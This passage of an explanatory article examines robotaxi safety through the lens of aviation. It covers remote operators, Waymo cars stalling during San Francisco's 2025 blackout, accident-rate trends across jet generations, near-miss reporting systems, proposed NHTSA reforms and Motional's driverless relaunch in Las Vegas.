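As a last resort, Tesla's operators can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles (16 km) per hour. Waymo's operators cannot drive its cars, and the company rejects a comparison with airline dispatchers. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), an executive who used to fly Navy jets points out that a dispatcher monitors a flight throughout, while Waymo's operators only respond to particular requests.

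Giving the car the final say resolves the question of priority raised by Überlingen, but it works only if the car can recognize bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote operator gave it incorrect information. Cummings, who studied drone operations before she turned to cars, also warns about delays. In an example of hers reported in Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026), an operator told a Waymo car to turn left because the video feed showed a yellow light, but the light had already turned red. None of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often their operators step in.

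### When many cars need help at once

In her MINDWORKS interview, Major gave the example of a remote operator handling an intersection where the traffic light is out and an officer is directing traffic. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, creating this situation across much of the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars handled the blackout fairly well at first, but requests built up as it continued into the evening. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

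SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. The larger number may count stops rather than cars, because *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA also says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

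Some arithmetic shows how quickly a queue can form. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote operators on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Suppose that 1,500 cars request help together and each request takes an operator 30 seconds. The operators can answer 140 requests a minute, so the last car waits

1,500 ÷ 140 ≈ 11 minutes

The 30-second figure is an assumption, and Waymo has not disclosed how long its cars blocked traffic. The real delays could have been longer, because a car waiting for an answer can block others, which may then need help too. One operator for 43 cars may be enough on a normal day, when the cars run into trouble at different times, but in a blackout every car has the same problem at once and follows the same cautious rule.

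Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so operators may have needed to free certain cars before others could move. He suggests that this is hard if a company treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. This supports Major's case for robots that coordinate with each other, although these cars all belonged to one company and could have coordinated without a common standard.

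Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power outages, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check that the company had added out of caution. The change helps less in emergencies that a single car encounters. In March 2026, a Waymo car making a U-turn blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A police officer who had been a bystander in Major and Shah's sense had to become the driver. Axios reports that he scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, then got in and drove it out of the way. The incident took less than three minutes, and the police said it had no serious consequences.

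## Learning from accidents and near misses

The blocked ambulance in Austin was a near miss, meaning it could have led to an accident but did not. The aviation industry has learned from near misses as well as crashes for decades, and Major and Shah want robot designers to do the same. They do not expect the early years to be free of accidents.

### Does new technology bring a spike in accidents?

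Major told MINDWORKS that accidents rose when airlines introduced glass cockpits, which replaced dials with screens, and again when they introduced flight management systems, the computers that handle navigation. Accidents fell steeply after each rise. She thinks some regression in safety is "a little bit inevitable" because people and complex technology interact in ways that testing and certification do not predict. Shah similarly told Computer Vision News that every new generation of aircraft brings a large spike in incidents and fatal accidents, even if its new features should make flying safer.

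The latest figures come from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which sorts Western-built jets into four generations. The rates are ten-year averages.

| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early jets with dials and simple autopilots | 2.45 (last plotted value) |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (last plotted value) |
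| 3 | 1980 | Glass cockpits and flight management systems | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 (2025) |

The steep fall is real, but these averages cannot confirm the spike, because Airbus starts each generation's line in its tenth year of service. Generation 4's line begins in 1997, and its first point blends the A320's early years, including the Strasbourg crash, with the years around them. Airbus also plots yearly rates for all jets together, which peak in the 1960s, when jets were new. That fits Major's claim, but it is only one peak, and Airbus attributes it partly to the small number of flights.

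A small fleet can produce a high rate by chance. Suppose a new aircraft has a true risk of one fatal accident per million flights, and the fleet makes 100,000 flights in its first year:

expected accidents = 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1

About nine such fleets in ten will have no fatal accident that year. In a fleet that has one, the measured rate is

1 ÷ 100,000 = 10 per million flights

That is ten times the true risk. If the fleet grows to 10 million flights a year, the measured rate will settle near 1 per million flights, and anyone looking back will see a spike and a steep fall even though the aircraft never became safer. Generation 4 jets made about 21 million flights in 2025, so one more crash that year would have added only about 0.05 to their yearly rate.

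Chance would not produce a spike in every generation, though, since most small fleets would have no accidents at first. If the pattern is as regular as Major and Shah say, inexperience may well explain it. When an aircraft is new, all its pilots are new to it, as the Strasbourg pilots were. But the pattern may be less regular than they say, because people remember an early crash better than an uneventful start, and neither Major nor Shah gave figures in these interviews.

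The cause of the decline is easier to study, because particular kinds of accident became less common when airlines adopted technology meant to prevent them. Generation 3 aircraft, which introduced navigation displays and terrain warnings, had an 87 percent lower rate than generation 2 of fatal accidents in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground. Generation 4 aircraft had a 91 percent lower rate than generation 3 of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture, which improved over the same decades. Comparing generations 3 and 4 in the same year removes some of the effect of those improvements, but airlines that fly newer aircraft may also train their crews better.

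Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79 percent of generation 4 flights in 2025. The comparison leaves out the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. Including this one accident would change a ten-year average only slightly.

Even if an early spike in the fatal accident rate is unavoidable, it need not cause many deaths. At 10 fatal accidents per million trips, 100,000 trips would result in one fatal accident on average, and 10 million trips would result in 100. This is a good reason to find problems while a fleet is small, and finding them depends on what investigators ask when something goes wrong.

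### The worker and the cage door

Industrial robots kill a few people every year, Shah told MINDWORKS, and the first explanation is often that the victim broke the rules. In her example, a robot works inside a cage because it is dangerous to be near. A worker defeats the safety mechanism on the door, goes in while the robot is running, and gets hurt.

Shah then asks why the worker did it. The robot was not working properly, so someone had to keep going in to restock it. The worker did not shut it down first because restarting took a long time and the employer was monitoring productivity. These conditions make the accident look much less like one person's carelessness.

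Shah explains such accidents with the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed. Each layer of protection is like a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The cage had at least three layers: the door's safety mechanism, the shutdown procedure and the worker's own caution. If each failed independently one time in 100, all three would fail together only once in

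100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 times

But they were not independent. The slow restart and the productivity target gave the worker a reason to skip the shutdown and bypass the door, and doing this every day without harm would make anyone less careful. Multiplying the three numbers would therefore make the cage look far safer than it was. Shah calls the combination a perfect storm that will predictably kill people.

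An employer could let workers restock the robot from outside the cage, or stop counting safety shutdowns against them. Shah adds that a robot's intelligence can provide another layer of protection. For instance, a robot could stop when it noticed someone inside the cage, regardless of the state of the door.

The weakness of the Swiss cheese model is that holes are much easier to see after an accident than before one. The worker knew about the restocking problem all along, but reporting it would have meant admitting to a serious rule violation.

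### Reporting without punishment

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descending toward Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. The crew reported the near miss and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

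In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which works like this:

1. A pilot, controller or other aviation worker sends a confidential report to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

2. NASA's analysts read the report and may contact the person for details. They then remove names and anything else that could identify the people involved.

3. NASA adds the report to a searchable database and sends out alerts about urgent hazards.

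The FAA cannot use these reports to punish people, unless they involve accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns about it some other way. Aleksandar Bauranov, in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026), calls the system one of the most important sources of data for people who study aviation safety. Because reporting is voluntary, researchers cannot use the number of reports to work out how often a hazard occurs, but they can learn from a single good report that it exists.

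Major wants robots to improve in a similar way. She told MINDWORKS that aviation introduced automation over decades and used near misses to improve both machines and procedures, and that people are wrong to think of automation as all or nothing. A company could start with a safe but inefficient robot that stops and asks a remote operator for help when it can't handle a situation. Designers would then learn from each request what to work on next.

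This depends on the robot detecting when it needs help. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. Its software did not detect that she was pinned underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet (6 m). Pulling over is normally cautious, and the software had detected no reason to request help first.

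### Making one company's crash everyone's lesson

Bauranov uses the Cruise crash to argue that robotaxi companies do not learn enough from each other. Eight months later, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier and also tried to pull over. The barrier hooked onto the car, and the car pushed it along, scraping five parked vehicles. Bauranov says that robotaxis have since kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets.

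He contrasts this with what happened after Air France 447. Regulators required airline pilots around the world to train for stalls at high altitude, and Airbus replaced the speed probes on all its A330s and A340s. Bauranov is a principal at Boston Consulting Group and previously researched aviation safety at the University of California, Berkeley, with the FAA and NASA, so it is not surprising that he looks to aviation for a model. His proposals are specific enough to judge on their merits:

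- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, would create a common set of categories for incidents and dangerous behaviors.

- When one company's cars showed a serious hazard, NHTSA could order every company to test for it, fix it and prove the fix by a deadline. It would define the dangerous behavior and leave each company to decide how to change its software.

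- Companies would have to report more than crashes, including emergency braking, sensor problems, unplanned shutdowns of the driving system and interventions by remote operators.

- Independent investigators would publish analyses of some serious incidents, and a confidential system would collect voluntary reports of near misses.

The cross-company orders address a gap in NHTSA's recall power. According to Bauranov, NHTSA can force a company to recall vehicles that share a defect, which works well for a faulty ignition switch. But two companies can write different software that makes the same mistake, and recalling one company's fleet doesn't fix the other's.

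NHTSA tried something similar in July 2026. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that the agency told developers to present solutions by the end of the month because driverless vehicles were entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. Like Bauranov's proposal, the demand described a behavior and covered the whole industry. Bauranov would go further and have Congress give NHTSA explicit power to make each company prove that it had fixed the problem. The demand did not prevent Waymo's November recall over police hand signals.

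Near-miss reporting would be harder to copy, because a robotaxi has no pilot to notice that something was wrong and report it. Its logs record far more than a pilot remembers, but a hard stop for a plastic bag and a hard stop for a child may look alike in a list of braking events. Remote operators, passengers and bystanders could supply some of the judgment that logs lack. Any rule that protects honest employees from punishment would also need limits, so that a company could not use it to hide something like the dragging that Cruise left out of its crash report.

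### What US companies must report now

Federal rules cover crashes. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025 and runs for three years from when NHTSA issued it, a company has five days to report a robotaxi crash if:

- someone dies or goes to a hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle in the crash hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
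- an airbag deploys; or
- a vehicle needs towing.

The rule applies if the automated system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. Companies report less serious crashes monthly, generally when they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Under this order, a crash has to involve a physical impact, so a company does not have to report a robotaxi that brakes hard and misses a child by a few inches. NHTSA can still investigate near misses it learns about in other ways. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep their written account of a crash confidential, and Bauranov says Tesla's accounts are redacted in the public database. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, complained that the latest version of the order dropped some earlier requirements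 and did little about underreporting.

The Trump administration was also developing safety requirements for how autonomous cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). These could prevent some accidents, but there would still need to be a way to find hazards that nobody has thought to regulate.

### Is aviation the right model?

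Aviation's methods rely on trained crews and a strong regulator. Robotaxi companies can train their own staff to report problems, but not the people their cars encounter. NHTSA, which Bauranov says lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, is also weaker than the FAA. Good cockpit design alone did not make flying safe, so designers who copy only the design should not expect the same results.

Aviation once lacked safety institutions too, so robotics could still develop similar ones. In the 1920s, stunt pilots opposed federal licensing, but aircraft manufacturers wanted safety rules because frightened people would not buy tickets. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. Robotaxi companies have a similar commercial reason to want trustworthy rules, and a fleet under one company's control is easier to regulate than millions of individual drivers.

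Another objection is that aviation took too long to become safe. By Bauranov's figures, fatal accidents per mile fell about tenfold between the 1920s and 1930s, again by the 1950s, and again by the 1970s. He expects robotaxis to learn faster, because only a few companies operate them, their logs let engineers replay a crash, and a software update can reach every car quickly. But an update can spread a new fault just as quickly, while a pilot's bad habit mostly doesn't spread to other pilots.

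Slow learning could also cost lives if robots already drive more safely than people. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and Major told MINDWORKS that the chance to improve that record is one reason she is drawn to autonomous cars. Bauranov reports that Waymo had driven 200 million miles by February 2026 with two deaths, which he calls somewhat better than human drivers. Americans had 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, so at that rate 200 million miles would bring

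2 × 1.1 = 2.2 deaths

Two deaths is too close to the expected 2.2 to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. With so few deaths, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.6 per 100 million miles. The national figure also includes fast rural roads where robotaxis rarely go, and a robotaxi involved in a fatal crash did not necessarily cause it. Less serious crashes are more common and so provide better evidence. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) points to analyses from other companies that have begun to show fewer and milder crashes than human drivers have in similar areas.

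If robotaxis halved the death rate, they would have saved about one life over Waymo's 200 million miles. If they drove 1 percent of the 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year, they would save about 180 lives a year. The fewest lives are therefore lost to caution while fleets are small, which is also when designers learn the most from it about a new system. Most of Bauranov's proposals would not take any cars off the road anyway. The objection is stronger against long bans or limits on fleet size, especially once there is good evidence that a particular fleet is safer than human drivers.

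Accidents can also cause delay. After the Cruise crash and the incomplete report, regulators suspended the company's permit, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors eventually shut the company down.

### Motional's return to Las Vegas

Major's own company, Motional, had a different kind of setback when Aptiv, one of its two founding companies, withdrew its funding. Motional had given rides to more than 100,000 people through Lyft in Las Vegas between 2018 and 2023, and in 2023 it had begun driverless trips for selected Uber riders. The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that Motional paused its commercial service and cut about 40 percent of its staff in 2024. Hyundai, the other founder, invested another $1 billion.

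Motional used the pause to rebuild its technology around large learned driving models. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) describes the result as one system that handles everything from sensing the road to steering. Such a system can be harder to check than one with separate parts, because engineers cannot as easily find which step went wrong. However, Motional's self-assessment describes a separate emergency brake with its own sensors and control hardware.

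The return to service followed the gradual path that Major recommends. Motional's cars became available through Uber in Las Vegas on March 13, 2026, with a human operator behind the wheel. In *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas*, Major (2026) wrote that the company would use this phase to collect riders' feedback and make the service comfortable before removing the operator.

Motional's driverless Uber rides began on December 2, 2026. AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026), a summary of news reports, says the service excludes the airport and highways. Riders can switch to a human driver. Starting small limits how many people an unexpected fault could harm, but caution may not be the only reason for it, since Motional says faster growth also depends on a new vehicle and cheaper sensors and computers.

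The self-assessment, which Motional published before the driverless launch, explains how the company decides that its software is ready:

- Each major release goes through the equivalent of 15 years of simulated driving. Engineers also replay events from real roads to see how new software would have handled them.

- Staff test rare and dangerous situations on closed courses, and then test the cars on public roads.

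- A safety review board examines the evidence and decides whether to release the software. The evidence forms a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

This process fits Major's view that developers should test every big change before release. Motional also says that TÜV SÜD, an independent assessor, confirmed that its safety case follows an industry standard. The assessment is useful evidence about Motional's methods, but it does not measure how often the cars crash.

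Motional reports more than 2 million autonomous miles "without an at-fault incident", but its self-assessment gives no number or rate of crashes and does not explain who decided fault. More than a million of Motional's autonomous miles were in Las Vegas, some with safety operators on board, and the company has not disclosed how many were driverless. At the average American death rate, 2 million miles of driving would result in about 0.02 deaths, so even a car much more dangerous than a human driver would probably have killed nobody over that distance. The launch shows only that Motional judged the cars ready.

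Internally, Motional has adopted much of what aviation learned about reporting. Employees can raise concerns anonymously, investigators take what the company calls a non-punitive approach, and a "Red Button" report can lead managers to ground the whole fleet. But the self-assessment describes no regular way of passing these reports to competitors. If a Motional employee notices a hazard on the Las Vegas Strip, Zoox may not hear about it, even though its robotaxis drive the same streets. TWA similarly did not hear about United's near miss in 1974.
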